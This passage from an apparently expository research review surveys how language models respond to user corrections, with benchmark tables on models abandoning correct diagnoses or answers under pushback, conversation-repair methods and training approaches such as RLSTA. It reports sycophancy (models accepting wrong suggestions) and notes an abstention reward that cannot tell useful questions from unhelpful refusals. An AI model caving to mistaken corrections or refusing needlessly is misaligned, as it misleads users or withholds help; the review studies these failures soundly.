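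They ran three versions. In one, the model had to choose the right diagnosis and defend it against the wrong ones. In another, every diagnosis on offer was wrong, and the model had to keep answering "none of the above". In the last, the model had correctly answered "none of the above", and the new option was either the right diagnosis or another wrong one. These are the results on difficult cases from JAMA, a medical journal, in per cent:

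| Model | Kept the right answer | Kept "none of the above" | Accepted the right answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.2 | 49.0 | 92.9 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 19.2 | 94.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 60.2 | 19.2 | 88.2 | 46.9 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Average of 17 models | 38.9 | 19.8 | 70.6 | 47.7 |

GPT-4o accepted valid corrections slightly more often than GPT-5.2, so a test of those alone would have ranked it first. But it also accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions. GPT-5.2 kept a correct diagnosis almost as often as it had picked one from the full list (78.5 per cent), but it abandoned "none of the above" about half the time. An abstention seems harder to maintain than a specific diagnosis, perhaps because each new option might be the missing answer.

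The paper also reports large drops in abstention compared with a single message. These drops aren't reliable because its table of abstentions repeats the single-message scores from its table of correct answers. The final rates above don't depend on those single-message scores.

Guo, Yan and colleagues say a model is "blind switching" when it accepts right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, and they attribute this to a tendency to agree with the user. Qwen-3 32B does this, but its rates are near 50 per cent, which looks more like random choice. A model that always agreed would accept close to 100 per cent of both. Most of the other models could distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, since the average gap between the two rates was 23 percentage points.

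The models also had to answer directly, without reasoning first, which may make them look worse. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before their final answer. On one set of science questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned 3.6 per cent of its right answers whether the limit was 96 or 1,024 tokens, but the longer limit raised the share of wrong answers it fixed from 21.3 to 49.6 per cent. On a broader set of questions, the longer limit also raised the share of right answers it abandoned, from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent, although overall accuracy still improved.

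### Scoring both sides

Early tests often measured only whether a model resisted misleading follow-ups. *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025), for example, found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 29 per cent after one misleading follow-up to 5 per cent after seven. A model that ignored every follow-up, including valid corrections, would have shown no decline.

A two-sided test reports two numbers:

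- the *valid revision rate* $V$, the share of valid corrections after which the model makes the required change
- the *invalid revision rate* $I$, the share of mistaken corrections after which the model gives up a correct answer

A good system has a high $V$ and a low $I$. If a fraction $q$ of the corrections are valid, the share of cases that the system handles properly is

$$\text{accuracy} = qV + (1-q)(1-I)$$

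Suppose that two systems each receive 100 valid and 100 invalid corrections. All the numbers below are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid revision rate | 95% | 55% |
| Invalid revision rate | 45% | 5% |
| Accuracy, half the corrections valid | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy, 90% valid (a writing assistant) | 91% | 59% |
| Accuracy, 20% valid (a medical helpline) | 63% | 87% |

System A accepts too many corrections and System B too few, but they have the same average accuracy and the same 50-point difference between their two rates. Only the separate rates show that A suits the writing assistant and B the helpline. A developer should also consider how much harm each error does, since accepting a wrong dose is worse than making a user repeat a request about tone.

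The valid revision rate should count a revision only if the new answer is right. When the user suggested 36, Mistral replaced 78.9 per cent of its wrong answers to solvable problems with new wrong ones, which would count as successes if every revision did. Corrections of intent and of fact need separate scores, and a message containing both should get one for each. Valid and invalid corrections should use the same wording, or the model might learn to recognise the mistaken ones by their tone.

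Testers also have to decide what makes a correction valid. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that an update should be judged by the support available at the time, because the model has no access to the correct answer. By this standard, a model can reasonably accept a false claim from a credible source, or be right only by luck when it accepts an unsupported guess. A test should therefore record both the evidence the user gave and whether the claim was true.

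"Are you sure?" is neither valid nor invalid, since it gives no reason to change anything. It can still help if it makes the model check its work. If $a$ is the accuracy before the challenge, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the model fixes and $k$ the share of right answers that it abandons, then Lee shows that accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

The challenge therefore helps only when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For DeepSeek in the maths experiment, this break-even point is at most 69 per cent on the solvable problems. The model's initial score on them was 95 per cent, so reconsidering lowered it. On the unsolvable problems, the break-even point is at least 60 per cent and the initial score was 18 per cent, so reconsidering raised it.

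The same ratio predicts where accuracy settles if the user keeps asking. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) estimates that repeating "Are you sure?" would eventually lower Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on maths questions from 41.4 to 25.8 per cent.

### Whether resisting sycophancy makes models stubborn

The 2026 evidence suggests that models that resist mistaken corrections often resist valid ones too. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer when it came from the user and when it came from a source the prompt described as reliable. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21 per cent of the time and the reliable source 27 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78 per cent of the time and the reliable source 98 per cent. Half of the suggested answers were right, so if right and wrong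 answers count equally in these rates, Opus 5 accepted at most 54 per cent of the right answers from the reliable source. Opus 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 but also much less likely to accept good evidence.

A difference between two models could have many causes, so changes within a single model are more informative. Instructions against sycophancy made models follow both the user and the reliable source less often, and the two drops were strongly correlated (0.87 in the frontier models). In two small open models, the researchers removed 1,000 weights selected using only examples of sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, even when their original answers were wrong.

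Training can have the same effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep correct answers when a user disagreed without giving evidence. On fact-checking questions, this made Llama-3.1-8B 32.9 points less likely to give in to such disagreement, but also 53.7 points less likely to fix a wrong answer when it received a note with the evidence. On questions about obscure people and works, the same kind of training made the model 41.9 points less likely to give in and 9.6 points *more* likely to use the evidence. The trade-off is therefore common but not inevitable. Training on both behaviours together removed it in some cases but not others.

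Even before this training, all four models used the evidence less often when it appeared as the user's opinion ("I think...") than when the same text appeared as a reference note. The average difference was 7 to 15 points, depending on the model. A user with a valid correction may therefore do better to paste the source than to paraphrase it.

The side effects of making a model less agreeable can also be much smaller than the benefit. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3-8B to make it disagree more. Agreement fell by 89 per cent on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, such as cats versus dogs, and by 14 per cent on true statements, such as that the Earth is round. A test that used only false statements would not have shown the loss on true ones, because the model already rejected nearly all the false statements.

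Lee gives some reason to think that fixing wrong answers and abandoning right ones can be separated. When replies were cut short, a signal inside the models that predicted whether they would fix a wrong answer also helped to predict whether they would abandon a right one. When the models had room to finish reasoning, the signal no longer helped to predict whether they would abandon a right answer. But Lee's attempt to suppress sycophancy, which used answers without reasoning, also almost eliminated self-correction.

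All these experiments concern facts or opinions. They don't show whether a model trained to resist false claims would also resist a user who says the memo is for a different meeting, so a developer who adds such training should separately test corrections about what the user meant.

### When validity is unclear

The right response to a doubtful correction depends on who can settle it. If the model can check the claim, it should do so before it agrees or refuses. It can redo the sum, run the code or look up the source, and then report what it found. If only the user knows the answer, as with the length of the outage, the model should ask. If a mistake would be easy to undo, it can instead state an assumption and continue. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* similarly describes models that help users make their own decisions but also clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback.

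Sometimes it isn't immediately clear whether a correction is valid. Suppose a user says, "I'm a nurse, and that dose is too low", but the model's reference supports the original dose. The user's claimed expertise is some evidence, though the model can't verify it. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight such a claim deserves, because that depends on the system's role and the stakes. Here the stakes are high, so the model should leave the dose unchanged, show the reference, and ask which guideline or patient detail supports the higher figure. If the nurse then explains that the patient weighs 110 kilograms and the reference assumes 70, the model has a reason to recalculate.

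## Repairing a conversation already under way

Once a correction is known to be valid, the ways to get an answer free of the old framing differ mainly in how much of the conversation they keep. Keeping more means the user has to repeat less, but it also leaves more of the old framing in the model's input.

### Starting afresh with one complete request

The simplest repair is to open a new conversation and put everything into the first message. The memo user would paste in the original notes, say they are for an engineering postmortem, and ask for an account of why the rollout failed. The new conversation doesn't include the board draft, so the model can't copy it.

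Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the coding agent Claude Code, recommends starting a clean session after two failed corrections on the same issue. It says that a clean session with a better prompt almost always works better than a long session full of corrections. This advice comes from engineers' experience rather than an experiment, but experimental evidence supports the general idea.

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automated the restart for requests that arrive in pieces. Their system has the model rewrite all the user's messages so far as one prompt, answers that prompt in a fresh context, and continues the conversation from there. These are GPT-4o's average scores:

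| Task | One message | Several turns | Several turns with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 82.9 | 61.3 | 76.3 |
| Database queries | 91.7 | 42.3 | 95.7 |
| Tool calls | 97.1 | 65.0 | 82.0 |
| Captions for tables | 32.2 | 20.5 | 27.0 |
| Maths | 91.9 | 67.9 | 89.3 |

The first two columns come from Laban and colleagues' earlier runs, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall improvement is large. How well a restart works depends on the request that begins it. Across five models and five tasks, the only score that fell was Llama-3.1-8B's on captions (13.3 to 12.3), because the model struggled to rewrite prompts that contained whole tables.

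The system restarts when the model suddenly becomes less certain about its next words. It measures this by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} P(v)\log P(v)$$

Here $P(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. The system averages $H$ over each reply and restarts if the average rises by more than a set amount from one turn to the next. In a small test with Llama-3.1-8B, this method did better than restarting at random or at fixed intervals. On tool calls, it needed fewer restarts than either alternative. On database queries, it made 96 restarts, compared with 44 at fixed intervals, so some of its advantage there may come from restarting more often.

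This trigger may not suit the memo, because an assistant that confidently continues in the board-meeting style might show no rise in entropy. The user's correction is a more obvious signal, and a developer could restart the conversation whenever the user makes one. Each automatic restart requires two extra passes through the model.

The main drawback of a manual restart is that the user has to restate everything that is still valid. The new request must also include the correction. If the user pastes in the same ambiguous sentence about "tomorrow's review", the assistant may well write another board memo.

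Going back to an earlier point in the same conversation is less drastic. Claude Code saves a checkpoint at every prompt, and the user can restore the conversation, the files or both. The memo user could return to the first message and replace "tomorrow's review" with "tomorrow's engineering postmortem". But Anthropic warns that checkpoints cover only changes made with Claude's file-editing tools. If the agent used a shell command to create a database table under the old framing, the table will remain after the rollback, and the agent may find it and build on it.

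*Mutable Transcripts* (2026) proposes a chat interface in which users can correct, prune or reframe any earlier turn. The memo user could then delete the board draft and keep useful messages that came after it. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) instead has programmers explore an idea in a separate branch so that it never enters the main conversation. In its tests, branching helped most in complex scenarios, but the test conversations contained deliberately irrelevant detours, which real ones may not.

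### Telling the model to discard its assumptions and rebuild

A user who doesn't want to start again can tell the model to drop its earlier assumptions and write a new answer from the clarified request. Lin and colleagues call this a rollback, although the old messages stay in the input. The instruction raised success from 17.5 to 27.5 per cent and cut measured residue from 0.100 to zero.

These percentages would fit as few as 40 conversations in each condition, with 11 successes with the rollback and 7 without it. A difference of four conversations could easily be chance. Even with the rollback, 72.5 per cent of the answers failed. Lin and colleagues treat the result as a check on the cause of the failure rather than as a general solution, and it fits their view that models normally patch an old answer instead of rebuilding it.

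A much larger experiment gives less reason for optimism. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, had a simulated user insist more and more strongly on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then withdraw the pressure. The experiment covered seven small open models and two sets of questions, which makes 14 combinations. A repair counted as successful if the model's behaviour returned almost exactly to what it was without the pressure:

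| Repair | Combinations restored (of 14) |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier claims | 2 |
| User admits the claims were wrong | 2 |
| System message warns about the claims | 2 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| Reconstruction of the facts and the task replaces it | 12 |
| Conversation deleted | 14 |

The perfect score for deletion is nearly guaranteed, since the model then receives almost the same input as in the comparison. The standard is strict, so verbal repairs with very different effects can all score low. On questions about common misconceptions, asking Qwen2.5-7B to ignore the claims lowered the probability of the user's wrong answer from 0.926 to 0.107, close to its normal 0.096. On harder questions, the same request lowered Mistral-7B's probability only from 0.915 to 0.750, far above its normal 0.091.

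Deleting only some of the messages that argued for the wrong answer was not enough either. In the five combinations with the most persistent errors, a reset left the probability of the wrong answer 0.462 above normal. Also removing the most insistent message reduced the excess to 0.408, and removing the two strongest levels of pressure reduced it to 0.278. The probability returned to normal only when all of these messages were gone. A user who deletes the latest bad draft but leaves two earlier ones may see a similarly small improvement.

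Lin and colleagues told the model to rebuild from a stated requirement, whereas most of Shnaidman's verbal repairs were only instructions about what to ignore. When Shnaidman kept the whole conversation but added trusted evidence, accuracy rose from 36.8 to 92.9 per cent. That evidence came from the answer key, and a real system would rarely have anything as good for a factual question. But users are the authority on what they want, so they can supply equally reliable evidence by stating it.

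A rollback message should therefore give the correct request in full. For the memo, it might read: "Discard the board version, including its structure and tone. Write a new memo for the engineering postmortem that explains why the rollout failed. Keep the dates and figures from my notes." Without the last sentence, a model could take "discard" too literally and drop facts the user still needs.

Even restating the request in full may not completely restore the model's performance. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* found that, on database queries, GPT 5.5 still scored lower than it did in a single turn when every message included the true request.

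### Settling the ambiguity before writing again

Both repairs work only if the user's meaning is now clear. If it isn't, the assistant may guess wrong again in the next draft. For example, a user who says "Actually, it's for the engineers" has identified who will read the memo but hasn't said whether they want a postmortem or a proposal.

Lin and colleagues compared four ways of responding to ambiguous requests:

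| Policy | Committed to a wrong reading (%) | Residue score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0 | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3 | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0.0 | 0.40 |
| Ask, then rebuild from the clarified request | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The 0.40 here and the 0.100 in the rollback trial come from separate experiments, so comparing them doesn't show that asking first leaves more residue than an ordinary correction. The trials are also very small. The results for listing assumptions could have come from as few as 11 conversations, with a total of 3 wrong commitments and 9 points of residue.

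The zeros in the middle column are almost guaranteed, because a model that has to ask before it answers has little opportunity to commit to a reading. The residue scores are more interesting because models that asked first still left some traces of the wrong reading, which disappeared when the models also rebuilt the answer from the clarified request. If this holds up in larger trials, an assistant needs to ask a good question and then stop using whatever it had assumed before the user replied.

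Listing possible readings is a poor substitute for deciding between them. In a larger experiment, Lin and colleagues had models keep track of several readings as they worked. Average residue was 1.029, compared with 0.177 for models that used only the conversation history. Increasing the number of readings from one to five raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 4.7 to 19.1 per cent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 22.6 to 5.0 per cent. Apparently, listing readings can keep a wrong one under consideration if the model never rules it out.

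Questions also take up the user's time. Lin and colleagues suggest asking only when the answer would change the output substantially. If $s$ is an open question, $y$ is the output and $\tau$ is a threshold, the assistant should ask when

$$\text{Impact}(s, y) > \tau$$

For the memo, "which review?" easily passes this test, while "should the headings be bold?" doesn't. The developer still has to work out how the assistant can estimate the impact before it knows the answer. All the test requests were deliberately ambiguous, so the experiment can't show how many needless questions an assistant following the policy would ask in ordinary use. A developer can track this by measuring the improvement per question, as *LHAW* (2026) does for agents on long tasks.

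For large programming jobs, Anthropic recommends having Claude interview the user and write a specification, which the user then starts a fresh session to carry out. The interview settles ambiguities, and the fresh session keeps the earlier discussion, including any rejected ideas, out of the input. The overhead isn't worth it for small jobs, and Anthropic suggests skipping the plan if the user could describe the code change in one sentence.

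### Keeping a list of active requirements

In a long conversation with many changes, a user can't restate the whole request every time, but the system can keep a list of the active requirements and give it to the model before each answer.

The difficult part of repairing a conversation is removing whatever depended on an old requirement. Suppose a user asks for a script to back up files on Windows, and the assistant decides to write a batch file, which is a Windows format. The user then says the script will run on Linux. A summary of the conversation might correctly replace "Windows" with "Linux" but keep the decision to write a batch file, which the user never asked for.

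StateForge, the system by Zhang and colleagues, is designed for such cases. It works as follows:

1. After each user message, a model called the tracker updates the list. If the user withdraws or replaces a requirement, the tracker deletes the old one.
2. The list separates what the user said from what the assistant concluded. When a requirement goes, the tracker also deletes the conclusions that relied on it. In the example, "Windows" and "batch file" both disappear.
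3. StateForge inserts the list between the earlier conversation and the new message. The model receives the current requirements just before it answers. The earlier text stays unchanged, so the system can reuse its stored processing of that text, which saves money.
4. A separate tracker records the required output format. A final check compares the answer with it and can have the model try again.

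On the main IntentFlux test set, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.367 in the changing dialogue, 0.467 with StateForge, 0.549 with the true final request, and 0.778 in the single-turn control.

StateForge recovers 0.100 of the 0.411 lost (95 per cent confidence interval 0.030 to 0.171), and a perfect list would recover another 0.082. The remaining 0.229, more than half of the loss, persists even when the input includes the correct request, so better tracking alone can't recover it. The input also still contains the old messages and answers, which probably cause much of this remaining loss, although the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

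This suggests using the list to open a new conversation instead of adding it to the old one. This approach is similar to the rewriting component that Liu and colleagues tested. It would keep the tracker's record of changes and remove the old messages from the model's input, but it would also lose anything useful that the tracker didn't record.

Earlier turns don't always do this much harm. On delivery, shop and travel tasks with live tools, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.764 when the true final request was added to a conversation in which the request had changed, higher than the 0.697 it scored when the request never changed.

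It is also unclear whether StateForge needs its elaborate list. Zhang and colleagues reran it against two plain recaps that used the same number of model calls and a similar number of tokens. StateForge scored 0.428 and the recaps scored 0.441 and 0.403, but neither difference was distinguishable from chance. A developer should probably try a plain recap first because it is much easier to build, though it takes about as much compute to run.

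The tracker can be smaller than the main model, but performance drops if it is too small. In the rerun, a tracker with 9 billion parameters scored 0.399, not clearly different from the 0.428 scored with a 122-billion-parameter tracker. With 4 billion parameters the score fell to 0.312, and with 2 billion to 0.156. The smallest tracker may be worse than none, since the same main model scored 0.367 without a list in the original comparison. The two runs aren't strictly comparable, but StateForge's score differed between them by only 0.039.

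A list can also do harm if it records a guess as a fact. When Lin and colleagues had models maintain a single explicit record of the task, success hardly changed (44.6 per cent, compared with 43.2 without the record), but residue rose from 0.177 to 0.295. A list may have helped in IntentFlux because users there state their changes explicitly, whereas the requests in Lin and colleagues' study began with an ambiguity. Each entry should have a status, such as confirmed, tentative, unresolved or withdrawn, so that a guess like "Audience: board (tentative)" stays open to correction by the user.

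### Finding the faulty interpretation and removing only that

A list of requirements doesn't help if the assistant recorded one of them incorrectly and nobody notices until the user rejects the result. By then the list may have ten entries, and the rejection doesn't show which one is wrong. Restarting would remove the error along with everything the assistant got right.

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method for this situation. It starts from a list of everything the user might want, such as all available flights, and each recorded requirement rules some candidates out. After a rejection, Loci evaluates how plausible each remaining candidate is and which requirements would have to be wrong for it to be the right one.

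The score of requirement $i$ is the probability that it wrongly ruled out what the user wants:

$$c_i = \sum_{x} b(x)\,\bigl[1 - \tilde{\ell}_i(x)\bigr]$$

$b(x)$ is the probability that candidate $x$ is the right one, and $\tilde{\ell}_i(x)$ is 1 if the candidate satisfies the recorded requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The score therefore adds up the probabilities of all the candidates that the requirement excludes. To find those probabilities, Loci gives the rejected proposal a probability of zero and weights each other candidate by

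$$b(x) \propto p_0(x) \prod_i L_i(x), \qquad L_i(x) = \begin{cases} \rho_i & \text{if } x \text{ satisfies requirement } i \\ (1-\rho_i)\,q_i(x) & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

$p_0(x)$ is how likely the candidate was at the start, and $\rho_i$ is how much the developer trusts the assistant to record a requirement correctly. The term $q_i(x)$ allows some mistakes to be more likely than others, and can be set to 1.

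Suppose a user who wants to fly in the evening writes "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." by mistake. It has also correctly recorded "direct" and "under $300". It proposes the only flight that meets all three requirements, at 9 a.m., and the user rejects it. Four flights are left (the flights, prices and thresholds are invented):

| Flight | Departure | Stops | Price | Recorded requirements it breaks | Weight | Probability |
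|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 p.m. | None | $280 | Time | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.32 |
| B | 8 p.m. | None | $240 | Time | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.32 |
| C | 10 a.m. | One | $200 | Direct | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.32 |
| D | 7.30 p.m. | None | $400 | Time and price | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.04 |

The weights are based on the assumptions that the flights were equally likely at first, that the assistant records 90 per cent of requirements correctly, and that $q_i(x)$ is 1. Dividing each weight by their total, 0.252, gives the probabilities. The time requirement excludes flights A, B and D, so its score is 0.32 + 0.32 + 0.04 = 0.68. The score for "direct" is 0.32, and for the price it is 0.04.

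Loci then compares the highest-scoring requirement with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower threshold, Loci keeps the remaining requirements and continues. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, it removes the requirement without asking. Otherwise, it asks the user. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, the time requirement scores 0.68, so Loci asks, "Did you want to leave before 6 p.m.?" The user says no, and Loci removes the requirement. The other scores are below 0.4, so "direct" and "under $300" stay. Flights A and B now fit, and Loci can ask one more question to find out which the user prefers.

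If the upper threshold were 0.6, Loci would remove the time requirement immediately and ask one fewer question. But if the user wanted flight C, Loci would have discarded a correct requirement and kept the wrong one. The assistant would still propose only direct flights, and the user would have to reject at least one more proposal.

Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on games of Twenty Questions in which Llama-3.1-8B played both the assistant and the user. They counted the extra interactions needed to find the answer after a first failure. Questions, checks and wrong guesses cost one each, and removing a requirement was free:

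| Repair | Animals | Food | Objects | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start again | 43.67 | 46.71 | 56.88 | 20.09 |
| Check the latest interpretations first | 19.71 | 18.57 | 23.67 | 18.73 |
| Loci, always checking with the user | 12.05 | 11.19 | 15.29 | 9.36 |
| Loci with both thresholds | 10.62 | 7.10 | 10.83 | 4.00 |

With both thresholds, Loci took 46 to 79 per cent less effort than the best alternative, which was to check the latest interpretations first. Part of this reduction comes from removing requirements without a check, which the alternative couldn't do. When both methods had to check every suspect with the user, Loci took 35 to 50 per cent less effort.

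Starting Twenty Questions again set the assistant back because it lost every answer it had collected and could make the same mistake again. This is consistent with the advice to restart a chat, because a chat user can usually put the whole request into one message, while the assistant in Twenty Questions has to collect information one answer at a time.

How cautious a repair should be also depends on how hard it is to recover lost information. In a test on requests for hotels, restaurants and attractions, starting again took 3.17 further interactions, Loci with both thresholds took 2.63, and removing every suspect item without checking took 2.13. If the assistant wrongly deleted the hotel's area, it could recover it with one simple question, so checking first usually added more interactions than it saved.

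Morosini and colleagues also tested whether the model that made the mistakes could find them. When Llama-3.1-8B ranked its own interpretations by how likely they were to be wrong, recovery took 21.19 interactions on average, compared with 12.47 using Loci's ranking. This is no better than checking the latest interpretations first, which took roughly 20. If a model wrongly classes penguins as birds that can fly, it will record the wrong animals, and the same error will keep it from detecting the mistake. A stronger or different model might do better, but the experiment didn't test one. Until one is tested, asking a model which of its own assumptions was wrong may not be a reliable way to find the error.

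Loci assumes that the user's goal stays fixed, so if a traveller switches from Tuesday to Wednesday, it may treat a correctly recorded "Tuesday" as the assistant's mistake. It also needs a finite list of candidates that includes the right one. A developer can list flights or hotel bookings but not every memo a user might want. Morosini and colleagues suggest having a model propose candidates during the conversation, but they haven't tested this.

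### Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

The experiments use different models, tasks and measures, so their results can't provide a full ranking of the repairs. The choice of repair depends mostly on how much valid information the conversation contains and how easily the user can supply it again.

| Repair | Main cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation with one complete request | User restates everything still valid | The request fits in one message, or two corrections have failed |
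| Return to an earlier point | Later work is lost, and some changes to files or databases may remain | The mistake began at an identifiable message |
| Message to discard and rebuild | One message, but the old draft stays in the input | A first correction has failed and the right request is clear |
| Question before the next version | One turn of the user's time | The answer would change much of the output |
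| Recap or list of active requirements | At least one extra model call per turn | The conversation is long and the user changes many details |
| Loci | A list of candidates, a record of every interpretation, and thresholds to tune | The user has a fixed goal and chooses from known options |

The new answer, rather than an apology, shows whether any of these has worked. A repair has probably failed if:

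- **The old structure is still there.** The new memo has a section on root causes but still opens with strategy.
- **The answer has only grown.** New material sits next to the old material instead of replacing it.
- **A dependent choice has survived.** The script is now for Linux but is still a batch file.
- **The user has to repeat the correction.** A third attempt in the same conversation is unlikely to go better than a fresh one.
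- **Something valid has disappeared.** The memo no longer sounds like a board paper, but it has also lost the time of the outage.

If the signs are unclear, the user can put the complete request into a new conversation and compare the two answers. If the new memo opens with what broke and when, but the repaired memo from the original conversation still opens with strategy, it is better to continue from the new one.

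## Training models to act on corrections

The repairs above leave the model unchanged, so someone has to apply them in every conversation. Training might make them less necessary. Most of the methods below rely on the observation that a model can usually solve a task when the user states it in full in one message. Its response to the complete request can therefore serve as a training signal for its response at the end of a conversation.

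There is some evidence that models can still solve the problem during the conversation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed contextual inertia as the main cause of failure, compared one attempt per problem with eight. With one attempt, models did more than 20 per cent worse on average when the request arrived in pieces, and about 10 per cent worse when the user corrected mistakes in it. When models needed only one correct answer in eight attempts, the losses shrank to less than 7 per cent and about 2 per cent respectively.

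### Rewarding answers that fit the complete request

Their training method is called RLSTA, short for reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. RLSTA works as follows:

1. GPT-4o splits 800 grade-school maths problems into pieces. In some conversations the user supplies the pieces one at a time. In others the first message contains the whole problem with wrong values, and the user then corrects them one by one.
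2. A filter keeps a conversation only if the model is right more often with the complete, correct request than at the end of the conversation. This leaves 400 conversations with added information and 100 with corrections for the Qwen models, or 400 and 200 for Llama.
3. The model writes eight final answers to each remaining conversation, and each answer receives a reward.

The reward has two parts:

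$$R = R_v + \frac{1}{8} R_s, \qquad R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{\text{ref}}(m_t \mid i^{\text{full}}, m_{<t})\right)^{1/n}$$

$R_v$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. $R_s$ is the anchor. To calculate it, the researchers give a frozen copy of the original model the complete request $i^{\text{full}}$, without the conversation, and measure the probability it assigns to each of the answer's $n$ tokens. The root turns the product of these probabilities into an average, so a long answer doesn't score lower just for being long.

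In a hypothetical four-token answer, token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 give an anchor reward of 0.85. If the last token had a probability of 0.01 instead, the reward would fall to 0.28. In the physical therapy problem, the complete request never mentions the insurance that the model invented, so the frozen copy should assign that step a low probability. After RLSTA training, the model left out the insurance and gave the correct answer of $3,000.

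The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group of eight. The anchor's weight is only one eighth, so that even a correct answer with the lowest possible anchor reward scores above the average if at least one other answer is wrong. If all eight are wrong, a reward for correctness alone gives the model nothing to learn from, but the anchor still gives higher rewards to the answers that best fit the complete request.

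These are the results on maths, in per cent. "Correctness only" is GRPO without the anchor:

| Model | Pieces: untrained | Pieces: correctness only | Pieces: RLSTA | Corrections: untrained | Corrections: correctness only | Corrections: RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
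| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

RLSTA improves every model in both kinds of conversation, but the anchor helps much more when a request arrives in pieces, where it adds 4 to 8 points over the correctness reward alone. After corrections it adds 0.8 points on average, and Qwen2.5-7B does slightly better without it. Nearly all the improvement on corrections therefore comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on suitable conversations, which developers should try first if they can check answers automatically.

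Supervised training on each model's own correct single-turn answers worked less well than reinforcement learning, and lowered accuracy after corrections in three of the four models. Preference training, which also used the model's wrong answers as examples to avoid, lowered accuracy in all four. Llama's accuracy fell from 58.5 to 36.8 per cent. Both methods used fixed answers, whereas reinforcement learning scored answers the model produced during training.

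Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested conversations that combine details given in pieces with corrections. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 56.8 to 79.4 per cent when the user gave every detail wrongly before correcting any of them, but only from 54.2 to 60.0 per cent when the user corrected each detail immediately. Qwen3-4B gained about 25 points or more in both cases. The researchers didn't report results for the correctness-only reward on these conversations, so how much the anchor contributed to these gains is unknown.

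The side effects look small. Single-turn maths scores changed by between −0.9 and +3.3 per cent, and split coding tasks improved even though the training used only maths. The trained models' final answers still resembled their earlier answers when those had been useful, but resembled them less when they had been misleading. If the models had only learned to ignore their own text, the resemblance would have fallen in both cases.

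### Training a model to wait

Another approach is to train the model not to guess. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, point out that rewarding only correct answers encourages a model to attempt a full solution at every turn, because nothing else earns a reward. They therefore add conversations in which the user never supplies some of the necessary information, and reward the model for abstaining in them.

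Long conversations are hard to learn from at first because the model rarely gets the final answer right. Training therefore starts with complete problems and records the average reward. It then moves to problems split into two pieces, and adds another piece whenever the recent average reward reaches a set fraction of the average recorded on complete problems. The method raised the researchers' main multi-turn score from 62.6 to 75.1 per cent and the rate of correct abstention from 33.5 to 73.4 per cent.

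The program that grants the abstention reward only checks for the word "Abstain". It can't distinguish a useful question from an unhelpful refusal, so a developer would need a better reward before using this method in a product.

In defence of RLSTA, Chen, Zhang and colleagues raise a more basic limit of waiting, which is that a model has no reason to wait when a request looks complete but contains a mistake. The user's correction arrives only after the model has answered. The memo is a borderline case because the model could ask which review the user means, but only if it detects that "tomorrow's review" is ambiguous.

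In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) train a model to wait for missing information and combine this with self-distillation, in which the model learns to match in conversation the output it gives when the same task arrives in one message. The first stage is supervised training on example replies. While information is missing, these replies first put off answering and later ask for specific details. A judge model checks that each requested detail is missing and necessary. The example reply for the last turn is a correct answer the model itself gave when it received all the pieces of the task in a list.

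The second stage runs the model twice on the same problem. The "student" receives the conversation, including intermediate replies that it has just generated. The "teacher", a frozen copy of the original model, receives the list. Both then process the same final answer, which the teacher wrote, and assign probabilities to every possible next token at each position. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

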